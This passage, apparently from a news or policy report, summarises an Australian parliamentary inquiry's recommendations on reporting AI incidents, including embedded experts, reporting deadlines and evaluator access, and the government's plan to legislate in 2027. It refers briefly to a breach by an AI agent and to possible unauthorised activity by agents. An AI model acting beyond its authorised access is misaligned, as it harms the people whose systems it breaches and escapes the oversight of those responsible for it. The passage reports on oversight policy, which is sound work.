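The parliamentary inquiry, which began in August before the breach became public, has concentrated on how outsiders could learn of such incidents sooner. In October it advised the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. Its final report makes 46 recommendations, including deadlines for reporting incidents and "employee-like access" to company systems for evaluators, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. It also proposes that regulators should not penalise companies on the basis of their mandatory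 reports about possible unauthorised activity, although regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to keep quiet, but some might escape a penalty they deserved.

None of these recommendations changes the law by itself. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. Both companies acknowledged that, for now, they can choose whether to tell anyone about a breach by one of their agents.
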